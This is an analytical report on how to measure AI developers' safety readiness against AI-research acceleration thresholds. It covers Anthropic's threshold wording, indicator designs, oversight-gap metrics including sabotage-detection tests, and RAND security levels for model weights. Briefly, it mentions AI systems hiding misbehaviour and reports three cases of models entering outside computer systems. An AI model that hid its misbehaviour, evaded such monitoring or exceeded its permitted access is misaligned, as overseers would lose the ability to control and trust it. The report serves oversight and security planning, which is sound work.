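# Measuring safety readiness for AI acceleration thresholds

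## What an acceleration threshold is and why safety readiness matters to it

Frontier AI developers are the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Lawmakers need a more precise definition, and Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposes one. It covers companies that train models using more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

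Most of these companies publish a safety framework, which names dangerous capabilities in advance and sets out what the company will do once its models have them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy and has revised it many times since September 2023. One such capability is giving someone with an undergraduate science degree real help in making a biological weapon. Another, which is harder to picture, is doing AI research. Models already write code, run experiments and analyse results for the people who train the next models. If each generation helps produce the next one sooner, progress compounds, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that this had begun across the industry and had made AI advance "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026.

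An acceleration threshold is a stated level of AI-driven speed-up in AI research at which a developer's policy calls for some action. The speed-up is expressed as an acceleration factor, which is the current pace of capability progress divided by the pace before AI contributed much to the research. Anthropic sets its threshold at a factor of two, and OpenAI sets its "Critical" level at a factor of five. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company first added such a threshold in October 2024 because AI that advances AI development could bring rapid and unpredictable progress, "potentially outpacing our ability to evaluate and address emerging risks". This concern depends on both the pace of progress and the pace of safety work, but the threshold measures only the pace of progress.

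### The wording in force

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. The threshold is labelled "Automated R&D in key domains". Those domains include energy, robotics and weapons development, but for now Anthropic evaluates only AI research, where it expects models to be strongest and assessment to be easiest.

Anthropic will consider the threshold met in either of two cases. One is replacement: its models could stand in for all of its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The other is "dramatic acceleration", and this is the part that makes it an acceleration threshold. Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". The doubling has to hold against the rate the company would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and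 also against the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations. In symbols, the condition on speed is

acceleration factor = current pace ÷ (the larger of those two baseline rates) ≥ 2.

The threshold also requires that AI's own work on research or engineering, rather than more staff or computing power, be a plausible cause of much of the doubling. And the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

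"Double" here means making two normal years of progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, a developer in a normal year uses three times as much computing power and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain in effective scale. These gains multiply, so two normal years yield a factor of 81. A developer at double pace would achieve that in one year.

This is a much higher bar than doubling what researchers get done. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, left room for confusion between the two, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that the threshold concerns progress in aggregate capabilities. If computing power in the example still grows only threefold a year, algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at the evaluation nonprofit METR but wrote in a personal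 capacity, reaches a similar figure in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She estimates that algorithmic progress would have to be 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, and widens the range to 2 to 3 for uncertainty. Algorithmic progress needs both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, which raises her estimate to about ten. She calls the number very uncertain, and the model behind it is deliberately simple, though Anthropic staff have informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times in their own work. If this is roughly right, researchers at a company that crosses a twofold threshold are already working far more than twice as fast as before.

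Under the July revision, Anthropic also does not count the threshold as crossed if other sources of progress dry up and AI only keeps the overall pace steady, however much slower progress would have been without AI. This seems defensible from a safety standpoint, since a steady pace leaves the people building safeguards as much time as before. But the company had to revise the definition twice in five months, and it concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

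### Met in November 2026, on the strength of future models

Anthropic announced in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it had crossed the acceleration threshold. Zinner (2026) compared successive versions of the prospectus in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. On 26 October, the company warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after the fact. On 2 November, it added that it had previously failed to identify one in time. On 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold. It based this judgement on its expectations for future models and its "overall rate of progress", and not on the behaviour of the models it already had.

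One day earlier, the company had released Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mythos is the same underlying model as the generally available Fable, but only organisations doing approved cybersecurity or biomedical work can apply to use it. Zinner writes that in the system card, a technical and safety report published with the model, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

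Both statements can be true because the system card concerns one finished model, while the prospectus concerns the company's rate of progress from model to model. The words "observe or expect" also allow Anthropic to count models that do not exist yet. So a company can hold that its newest model falls short while forecasting that the next few will arrive at twice the old pace. The evidence on replacement does suggest that the model falls short. METR (2026), which tested Mythos 5.2 before release, thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research.

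The two statements are harder to reconcile on the pace of progress. The prospectus cites the company's "overall rate of progress" alongside its expectations, and that rate was presumably the same on 9 November as on 10 November. By then METR had published an estimate that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, and Cotra had concluded from it on 6 November that the company had already crossed the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objected to the system card's finding for much the same reason. He describes such judgements in general as "a function of vibes", in which the company gathers a lot of data, the numbers go up, and then somebody decides.

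There is a good case for letting expectations count toward a threshold. Benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for a clear trend will act late, and Anthropic's admission of 2 November shows that this has happened. But expectations give outsiders little to examine. As Zinner points out, the prospectus does not identify the future models or give the amount and date of the acceleration Anthropic expects from them, and METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen because Anthropic redacted them.

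### Absolute and relative thresholds

None of the conditions for dramatic acceleration concerns safety. The policy lists safeguards separately, in two columns next to the threshold. One column contains the company's own plans, which include ambitious security research, logging of all critical AI development work and systematic assessments of how its models behave. The other contains recommendations for the whole industry, including protection of models against theft by well-resourced attackers and a strong argument that the models are unlikely to cause catastrophe on their own. These are things to do at the threshold, and progress on them doesn't affect whether the company has reached it. Two developers with the same acceleration factor would reach the threshold at the same time, even if one had finished all of this work and the other had started none of it.

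A threshold of this kind is absolute because it compares the pace of progress with a fixed number, here twice the historical pace. A relative threshold would compare the pace of progress with the state of the safeguards. Amodei argued in relative terms in his September essay. He wanted companies to pace their gains in capability "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". He specified that this means taking long enough to align and safeguard their models, and having outside evaluators confirm that they have done so, but does not mean halting training. On this view, whether a given speed is too fast depends on how well prepared companies are.

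The two kinds of threshold can be far apart, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a dangerous capability is 24 months away at the old pace and the safeguard against it needs 18 months of work. If AI makes capability progress 1.5 times as fast, the capability arrives after 16 months, two months before the safeguard, but the speedup doesn't reach Anthropic's twofold threshold. If the safeguard needed only six months, a doubling would reach the threshold but still leave six months to spare. AI might also speed up work on the safeguard, and then the gap would depend on which of the two speeds up more, which can't be determined from the acceleration factor alone.

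Anthropic has made relative commitments before. It once pledged to pause if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research, but dropped the pledge in the February 2026 rewrite, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic explained the change as a collective action problem: if careful developers stop while careless ones carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It has since returned to the relative idea in other forms. On 30 November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The same day, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legal speed limits on self-improving AI and committed Anthropic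 to trying out a short waiting period before a new model may help build its successors. A broader policy framework on the pace of AI development is due by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). These steps have not yet changed the wording of the threshold.

There are good reasons to base an acceleration threshold on speed alone. Speed is a single quantity, and even that has been hard to define. Readiness is harder because somebody must decide in advance which safeguards a given capability calls for, and Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give specific detail on that. Earlier versions of its policy listed required controls for future models, but the company came to regard those lists as too rigid. A threshold relative to readiness also gives a developer a new incentive to overstate its safeguards, because a generous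 report would allow it to go faster. Whether a relative threshold is workable therefore depends a great deal on the quality of its indicators.

### The parts of readiness

Safety readiness is how far the measures needed for a given level of AI capability are in place and working. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, sorts the company's preparations into security (preventing theft and tampering), safeguards (preventing dangerous use), alignment and policy. Security and safeguards both stop people from using a model to cause harm, so they can count as one part, making three in total.

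- **Alignment** is whether the model itself does what its developers and users intend. A builder who has promised to get rid of a damp patch should mend the leak and not paint over the stain. A model that has to make a faulty program pass its tests should likewise repair the program and leave the tests alone.
- **Security** is whether the developer can keep control of the model against people who would steal or misuse it. A bank vault that opens only with two employees' keys is a familiar case, and a developer can apply the same rule to the files that contain a model.
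- **Governance** is whether somebody has the rules, the knowledge and the authority to step in. A health inspector who can walk into a restaurant kitchen and close it has all of these.

Alignment, security and governance progress at different speeds. Alignment is a research problem that AI may help with, but no one knows when it will be solved. Much of security is engineering that requires buying hardware and protecting buildings. Governance depends on the schedules of legislatures and agencies, and Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says the policymaking process "was built for a slower world". Even if alignment researchers could use AI to keep up with an acceleration, regulators might still be years behind, so a single grade for readiness could hide the most important gap.

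### Three tests for an indicator

Nobody can observe readiness directly, so a threshold has to rely on readiness indicators, which are observable quantities or statuses that each represent one part of readiness. A suitable indicator meets three conditions. The rule for measuring it is clear enough that two competent people would get the same answer. Its meaning stays the same from year to year, so that a change in the reading reflects a real change. Finally, someone outside the company can check it.

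One of Anthropic's goals shows how an indicator can do well on some of these and badly on others. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in February 2026 the company set out to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model past its safeguards. The method had to match or beat the combined ability of the hundreds of participants in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. The target date was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic declared the goal complete on 6 October 2026.

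That goal is measurable, or close to it, because it specifies what to beat and at what task. Comparison over time is harder. Anthropic finished almost three months early, but it had set the deadline itself, so finishing early doesn't show that the protection was ready before a model needed it. The bug bounty is also a changing baseline, since its participants may be better or worse next year. Outside checking is the goal's weakest point. Anthropic set the target, built the system and ran the comparison. Outsiders would need the jailbreaks to repeat that comparison, and no responsible developer would publish them.

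## Choosing the form of the comparison

A relative threshold needs a rule for setting speed against readiness. There are four plausible ones.

| Form | What it compares | Data it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level match | The safeguards required for the next capability level, and whether they are in place | Defined levels, the safeguards each one requires, and a test for "in place" | Gives no warning of how late a missing safeguard will be |
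| Readiness margin | The date a safeguard is ready and the date the capability arrives, in months | Forecasts of both dates and the speed-up in each line of work | Forecasts can be badly wrong |
| Progress ratio | The rate of safety progress divided by the rate of capability progress | Both rates, in units that can be divided | Safety progress rarely has such units |
| Share completed | Finished safeguards as a fraction of all those required | A fixed list and a rule for "finished" | Vital and minor safeguards count the same, and the list can change |

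The readiness margin suits an acceleration threshold best. It is the only form that covers both how far away the danger is and how much work remains, and because it is measured in time, it puts safeguards as different as a security upgrade and a new law on the same scale. But it requires an estimate of how long each safeguard will take, and nobody has one for much of alignment. Level match is the natural fallback for those parts.

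### Level match

Most frontier developers already use level match in their safety frameworks. These frameworks assign a set of safeguards to each dangerous capability level, and a developer that reaches the level without them has to hold back release or development. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release once a model reaches the "High" level, and during development once it reaches "Critical". METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve frameworks, of which nine define capability thresholds and eight set conditions for halting development.

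Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same twelve frameworks against 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They describe a level match as a pair of indicators, a key risk indicator that measures the danger and a key control indicator that measures the protection. When the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach a matching threshold.

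For an acceleration threshold, the level match should use the next capability level, because safeguards take time to build. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives this lead time as a reason to set thresholds early. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly requires signatories to define at least one measurable risk tier that their model has not yet reached. The acceleration factor isn't part of a level match, but it affects how far ahead a developer has to plan. If new levels arrive twice as often, the developer may have to start work now on safeguards for the level after next.

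The frameworks are least specific about the higher levels. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI described its security measures for "High" models in detail but not those for "Critical" ones. The version of Anthropic's policy they assessed, since replaced, described misuse safeguards precisely at a lower level, only as broad outcomes at the next, and not at all at the one above that. No developer gave a measurable target for misuse safeguards, such as fewer than 1% of jailbreak attempts succeeding. Eight of the twelve developers scored zero on targets for showing that a model won't cause harm on its own. Developers scored better on security, partly because they can borrow RAND's security levels, which grade protection by the strongest attacker it would stop.

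A level match also can't show that the required safeguards are the right ones. None of the twelve developers demonstrated that its pairs of thresholds would keep the remaining risk below a stated limit. The match also gives only a yes or no, so a developer one week from finishing a safeguard gets the same result as one that hasn't started.

### Readiness margin

The margin replaces yes or no with a number of months. Suppose a capability was D months away at the old pace and the acceleration factor is a. It then arrives in D/a months. If the safeguard against it needs W months of work at the old pace, and AI speeds up that work by a factor s, the safeguard is ready in W/s months. So

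readiness margin = D/a − W/s.

A positive margin means the safeguard is ready first. The formula treats a and s as constant. If acceleration is still increasing, the capability will arrive sooner than D/a, and a margin calculated from the current value of a will be too optimistic.

Even if both sides accelerate equally, so that a and s are the same, the margin shrinks, though it keeps its sign. Twelve spare months at the old pace become six at double the pace. Some steps take as long as before, however fast the research goes, and s is 1 for safeguards that AI can't speed up at all. Anthropic, for example, asks outside reviewers of its risk reports to comment within 30 days, and a reviewer who needs all 30 may still need them when the developer is moving twice as fast.

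Most capabilities require several safeguards, each with its own margin. The capability's overall margin is the smallest of these, because the developer isn't ready until the last safeguard is in place. Security, alignment and governance safeguards can be compared this way because their margins are all measured in months.

The estimates are the weak point. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of former roadmap items, gives an idea of how wrong they can be. On 2 April 2026 the company set a deadline of 15 May for assessing what a research environment with extreme security would need and cost. It finished on 30 September, so work planned for six weeks took six months. However, it completed the jailbreak-finding system almost three months early.

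Anthropic said the delay occurred because it had moved resources to other security work that it expected to improve safety more. This was a reasonable decision, but it shows that W depends on staffing and priorities as well as difficulty. An estimate of W is therefore of little use unless it includes who will do the work and what might take them away from it. D is even harder to estimate, because it requires forecasting when a model will first show a capability.

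### Why the ratio usually fails

Dividing the rate of safety progress by the rate of capabilities progress seems the obvious way to measure whether safety work is keeping pace. The capabilities rate is manageable to measure. One option is compute efficiency, which is based on how much computation a developer needs to reach a fixed score on a test. If that amount halves in a year, efficiency has doubled in a well-defined sense.

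A ratio with safety in the numerator is hard to interpret because most measures of safety are ordinal, meaning that they rank things without fixing the distance between them. Security level 4 (SL4) stops stronger attackers than SL3, but it isn't a third more secure, and the step from SL3 to SL4 may be far larger than the step from SL1 to SL2. RAND could have numbered its levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 without changing the levels themselves. A developer that rose from the second level to the third in a year would then have gained two points instead of one, and a developer that rose from the fourth to the fifth would have gained eight. Any ratio built on these points would change with the numbering, even though the developers' security stayed the same.

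A ratio with sound units would still leave out the starting position. Rearranging the margin formula shows that a safeguard is ready in time only if

s/a ≥ W/D.

The left side is the ratio of the two speed-ups. Whether it is high enough depends on the right side, which compares the work remaining with the time that was available at the old pace. If a developer started with more safety work than it had time to finish, it will still be late even if its safety research speeds up as much as its capabilities research. A ratio well below one can be enough when very little work remains.

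So the ratio is useful as an ingredient of the margin, provided somebody can measure it.

### Measuring safety progress and oversight

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics for how far AI has automated AI research and the effects of this. It suggests that safety work may speed up less than capabilities work because safety is harder to measure and AI systems may hide their misbehaviour, which can make it hard to tell whether a change has made a model safer.

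Three of their proposals would help to estimate s and a.

- Companies could test AI systems on safety research tasks and on capabilities research tasks, and compare how fast the scores improve.
- They could run controlled experiments on the same kinds of task with people alone, AI alone and mixed teams.
- They could survey their own staff and compare the speed-up that safety teams report with the speed-up that pre-training teams report.

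These comparisons avoid most of the trouble with ordinal grades, because both sides use the same kind of quantity, such as hours saved or tasks completed. Chan and colleagues consider the tests and surveys the easiest for companies to start with. The tests need new material, because existing ones mostly cover software engineering and few cover safety research. The surveys depend on people's impressions of their own productivity, which may not match their output. All three comparisons measure how much AI helps with the work rather than how much safer the models become, and a safety team could run twice as many experiments without finding a solution.

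The paper also covers oversight, which it defines as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. The oversight gap is the difference between how much oversight the process needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen this gap because AI produces more code and experiments for people to check, while the company may employ fewer researchers to check them and those researchers may lose touch with the details. Automation can also narrow the gap, for example if AI tools take over some of the checking. Even a company that is able to oversee the work may decide that doing so takes too much time.

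The most direct measure of the gap is the proportion of AI-generated work that turns out to have defects, grouped by how thoroughly people reviewed it. If the defect rate rises while the level of review stays the same, the process needs more oversight than before. Another measure is the percentage of attempts the company's oversight catches when researchers instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments in a test environment. People can compare these percentages over time as long as the tasks stay similar.

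Chan and colleagues deliberately track changes in the need for oversight rather than its absolute level, because people disagree about how much lost productivity oversight is worth. Their metrics can therefore show that oversight is getting worse but not that it has become inadequate, so a threshold based on them still requires somebody to choose the acceptable defect rate. Chan and colleagues also warn that many of the metrics lag behind events, that companies may define the categories differently, and that outsiders would struggle to verify figures the companies collect themselves. None of the metrics covers how quickly regulators adapt.

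### Share completed

A share is the easiest form to calculate and explain. If a capability calls for ten safeguards and seven are finished, readiness is 70%. It is also the easiest to misread, because it counts all safeguards equally, and the missing three might be minor paperwork or might include an essential protection.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap comes close to this form. One of its goals is to achieve "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. But Anthropic also writes that security is "fundamentally about the strength of the weakest link". If so, achieving a strong majority could leave the company about as exposed as before, because an attacker needs only one way in. Anthropic also expects to have accomplished "most of the goals" in the roadmap by the time AI can automate research. That could be true even if nothing on the security list were finished.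 Anthropic presents the roadmap as a way to push its staff towards ambitious goals, and a majority target may work well for that, but it would work badly as a condition for going faster.

The list of goals also changes. In May 2026 the Anthropic roadmap contained seven goals. By 19 October the company had completed three, retired one and added two, which left five. A report could defensibly give the completion rate as 43% (three of the original seven), 50% (three of six, excluding the retired goal) or 0% (none of the five on the October list, because Anthropic removes goals once it completes them).

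The retired goal was the only one under alignment. Anthropic had kept some parts of it going, such as regular alignment assessments, but it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it intended and had stopped routinely checking samples of training data because the checks found nothing new. It is now reconsidering which alignment goals are worth setting. Removing the goal raises the share from 43% to 50% and leaves alignment with no dated goal.

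### Averages and weakest parts

If a threshold uses one overall grade, somebody has to combine the grades for the separate areas. Suppose a reviewer gives a developer 4 out of 5 for alignment, 2 for security and 3 for governance. The overall grade would be 3 using the mean but 2 using the minimum.

Raising either alignment from 4 to 5 or security from 2 to 3 would lift the mean to 3.3, but only the security improvement would lift the minimum. The minimum makes more sense when all the safeguards are necessary. For example, good alignment doesn't make up for poor security, because a thief who copies a model can retrain it.

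The mean also depends on which numbers are assigned to the ordinal grades. The developer above has the same mean as one that scores 3 on everything. If the five grades were instead numbered 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the first developer would be ahead, by 4.7 to 4. If they were numbered 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, it would be behind, by 7.3 to 8. The minimum puts the second developer ahead under any numbering that keeps the grades in order.

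The choice can change the ranking of real companies too. Stelling and colleagues score frameworks on four dimensions and weight them equally. Anthropic gets 26%, 21%, 41% and 49%, and OpenAI gets 32%, 28%, 38% and 35%. By the mean, Anthropic leads by 34% to 33%. By the weakest dimension, OpenAI leads by 28% to 21%. (These scores concern what the companies wrote in their frameworks, and say little about what they do.)

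Taking the minimum lets one doubtful score determine the whole result and hides progress elsewhere. It is also too harsh where one safeguard can replace another. For example, close monitoring of a model might partly make up for weak evidence about its motives. Stelling and colleagues take the highest score when a company can reach the same objective in different ways. A sensible rule would be to take the highest score among alternative ways of meeting each requirement, then the minimum across requirements.

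Even then, a 2 for security has to mean roughly the same as a 2 for governance. The simplest way to ensure this is to tie every grade to a capability level, so that a 2 always means "adequate for models at level 2". The minimum grade is then the highest capability level for which every part of readiness is adequate.

### What to settle in advance

Whichever form a developer chooses, it can get almost any result if it settles the details afterwards. The four most important decisions are whose readiness counts, for which model, on what evidence, and who judges it.

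Several companies measure risk partly against their competitors. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, unlike the previous version, allows the company to justify releasing a model on the grounds that it adds little risk compared with competitors' models. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a competitor had developed the same capability without them. Under such provisions, one company's lower standards could become everyone's baseline. The Frontier Model Forum, however, has raised much the same objection to fixed thresholds as Anthropic did to pausing alone.

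A company can reasonably consider its competitors' safeguards when deciding what to do, but a measurement of its own readiness should leave them out, because a safeguard that wouldn't stop a thief doesn't get better when a rival's is worse. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has moved some way in this direction. It now requires risk reports to assess the absolute level of risk, and the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report if a comparison with competitors plays a major part in a decision to proceed.

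Speed and readiness have to refer to the same models. Anthropic declared its acceleration threshold met based on models it hadn't built yet, and it would make little sense to compare that forecast with safeguards adequate only for its current models. The comparison should also cover models a company uses internally, since these may do much of the research before any customer sees them.

Undefined words are the most common problem here. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because their frameworks relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without stating what would count. xAI was more precise in setting its limit for misuse at more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure. Google DeepMind's framework once described AI research as substantially accelerating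 "(e.g. 2x)" from 2020–2024 rates, but the next version dropped both the number and the dates. That change removed a specific claim that outsiders could dispute and made it hard to show that anyone has breached the threshold.

The evidence should also come from safeguards in operation, because a developer may not keep a written commitment. xAI had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card (a public summary of a model's properties and test results).

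Both internal and outside scorers can have conflicts of interest. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, but they also approve the company's plans. SaferAI, an outside organization where Stelling and colleagues did their study, had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third in their ranking. They disclosed this, had two more researchers review every score, and published their reasoning for all 780 combinations of company and criterion so that readers can check the basis for any score.

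The scorers also need a rule for changing the questions. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index, kept the same survey questions from one edition to the next so that readers could compare the answers. A readiness measure can't stay fixed, since new capabilities will require new safeguards. When the questions change, the scorers should grade the developer on both the old and new questions and publish both results.

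## Security levels as an indicator

Security comes closer than alignment or governance to having a ready-made scale. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, published by the American research organisation RAND, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5, after interviewing 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The levels grade how well a developer protects a model's weights, the numbers that the model acquires in training and that determine what it can do. A thief who copies the weights can run the model cheaply and without the developer's safeguards.

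### What the levels require

Each security level corresponds to an attacker. A system reaches a level if it would probably defeat that attacker and the developer also has all the measures from the levels below.

| Level | Attacker | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs, basic security training |
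| SL2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider, such as a senior researcher | Approval by more than one person for sensitive access, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
| SL4 | A hundred specialists, one year, up to $10 million, with a state's resources | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, four independent layers of security |
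| SL5 | A thousand specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, with a state's resources | Weights on a completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, eight independent layers |

The attacker's budget rises by factors of 10, 100, 10 and 100 from SL1 to SL5, which is another reason not to treat the steps between levels as equal. The standard of proof also changes at SL5, where it is enough that someone "could plausibly" claim the system can defeat its attacker, while a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" do so.

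A developer that is "likely" to defeat each attack still faces a lot of risk if the attacker can try again. Nevo and colleagues estimate that the most capable states can run more than a hundred SL4-type operations a year. If a developer has a 90% chance of defeating each one and a state makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%.

Nevo and colleagues at RAND (2024) considered SL5 "currently not possible" and thought a company would probably need help from national security agencies to achieve it. They gave five years as an example of how long it might take to develop and deploy the measures needed against the strongest attackers, but thought developers could carry out most of the report's urgent recommendations, such as reducing the number of people with access to the weights, in about a year. One of the main measures at SL4 is confidential computing, which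 uses hardware to protect the weights even while a chip is working with them. They expected this to be feasible in the near term, although it wasn't ready for production in mid-2024.

The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The lists of measures for SL4 and SL5 are a compromise between these views, and RAND didn't intend any of its lists as a formal standard.

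### Work on SL4 and SL5 since 2024

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) is a draft standard written for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from AI developers and government. The group wants developers to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware, because a developer that hasn't started on them can't catch up in six months.

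In this design, all model development takes place on a network with no outside connections. The weights sit in enclaves on that network that run only approved code. A physical limit on outgoing data would keep a thief from getting the weights out even if every other protection failed. Staff would have to carry larger amounts of data on encrypted physical media, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

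Two obstacles are largely outside a developer's control. Current AI chips can't do everything the design calls for, and chipmakers need years to add security features. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting of staff is enough or governments have to be involved. That is consistent with RAND's view that a company can't reach SL5 alone. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, from the think tank IFP, proposes a national effort to get there.

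Running a finished model securely looks easier than doing AI research securely. According to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, developers could build secure centres for running models today with proven technology, including devices that let data travel in only one direction. The centres would have fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. Those conditions might suit a government agency that uses a model for one job, but AI researchers constantly change their software.

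Anthropic has run into the same difficulty. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main research workflows under extreme security, mostly to find out how much this would reduce productivity. It had not focused on equally strong physical protection. It plans to put systems for running models into isolated environments first.

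Sources also disagree about which security level an acceleration threshold requires. Thiergart and colleagues describe a developer approaching fully automated AI research as a primary use case for SL5. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy recommended security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" at about the same point. A developer at SL4 would meet Anthropic's recommendation but fall one level short of SL5, so whoever sets a threshold has to specify the required level before anyone measures readiness.

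A developer whose AI systems discover better ways to train models has to protect those discoveries as well as its weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* contains a parallel five-level scale for protecting such insights and identifies 44 ways to steal them. Insights are harder to secure than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and a brief conversation can be enough to pass one on. A developer could reach SL4 for its weights and still have its research methods stolen. For an acceleration threshold, it makes sense to grade the security of both and use the lower grade.

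### Ways to establish a level

The easiest method is a checklist. An assessor goes through the measures listed for a level and records which ones the developer has. Because RAND's lists are estimates of the minimum, several missing measures are good evidence that the developer hasn't reached the level. Having every measure is much weaker evidence that it has reached the level, since a measure can exist without working.

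Anthropic's filters against biological weapons show how this can happen. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on contractors' traffic between May 2025 and April 2026. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, explains that the setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have flagged. These filters prevent misuse rather than theft, but an assessor with a checklist could have marked them as in place at any time in those eleven months.

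A checklist can also miss an attack route that nobody thought to list, such as a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure machine. Nevo and colleagues estimate that a state has more than an 80% chance of exploiting such copies at an ordinary technology company.

In a penetration test, specialists attack the system with the owner's permission. If they get the model weights, the developer has failed the test and knows how the attack succeeded. An unsuccessful attack shows only that these testers couldn't get the weights with the time, money and access they had. The testers' capabilities therefore have to resemble those of the attackers that the security level is meant to stop.

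A large developer can test a claim of SL3 fairly directly, because it can afford ten experts for several months. RAND's measures for SL3 include an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code. The developer can test a claim of SL4 only in part. It could still afford an SL4 attacker's $10 million budget, but it can't buy a state's ability to intercept communications or to give its operatives legal cover. Testers can make up for some of this by starting from inside the network, as if they had already broken in. A claim of SL5 has to rest mostly on argument, because no private test comes close to matching an SL5 attacker.

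An independent auditor can see what the developer can't publish, and can check whether the controls are running, who has exemptions and whether the developer fixed what earlier tests found. An audit's usefulness depends on the auditor's access and on having agreed requirements to audit against, which RAND's lists were never meant to provide. The SL5 draft could help because Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as an addition to NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that many high-security organisations already use. In a study of security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors, RAND identifies verification, such as an audit, as one of four elements needed to make companies comply, along with clear requirements, enforcement, and capable institutions to run the system.

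The weakest evidence of security is that no theft has been discovered. RAND notes that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that a state has stolen a model and that, if it has, there is a 20% chance the developer would find out within a year. After a year with no discovery, the assessor should lower the estimated chance of theft only to about 26%. Other kinds of incident can also go undiscovered. After Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had entered outside computer systems, the Office of Rep. Casar asked whether the company could affirm that there were no others.

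### What developers claim

Anthropic rates the security of its model weights on its own scale, which is easy to confuse with RAND's. It claims AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). According to ai.rud.is, the August 2026 risk report describes these protections as a defence against cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate espionage. They are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states that can chain together several unknown software flaws.

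RAND's SL3 covers threats from insiders, even a senior member of the research team, so ASL-3 falls at least partly short of it despite the shared number. But some of Anthropic's controls resemble measures from higher levels. For example, Anthropic limits how much data can leave its systems, and RAND lists a hardware version of this at SL4. Anthropic names ten such controls but has redacted caveats on six of them, and an outside reader can't tell which six.

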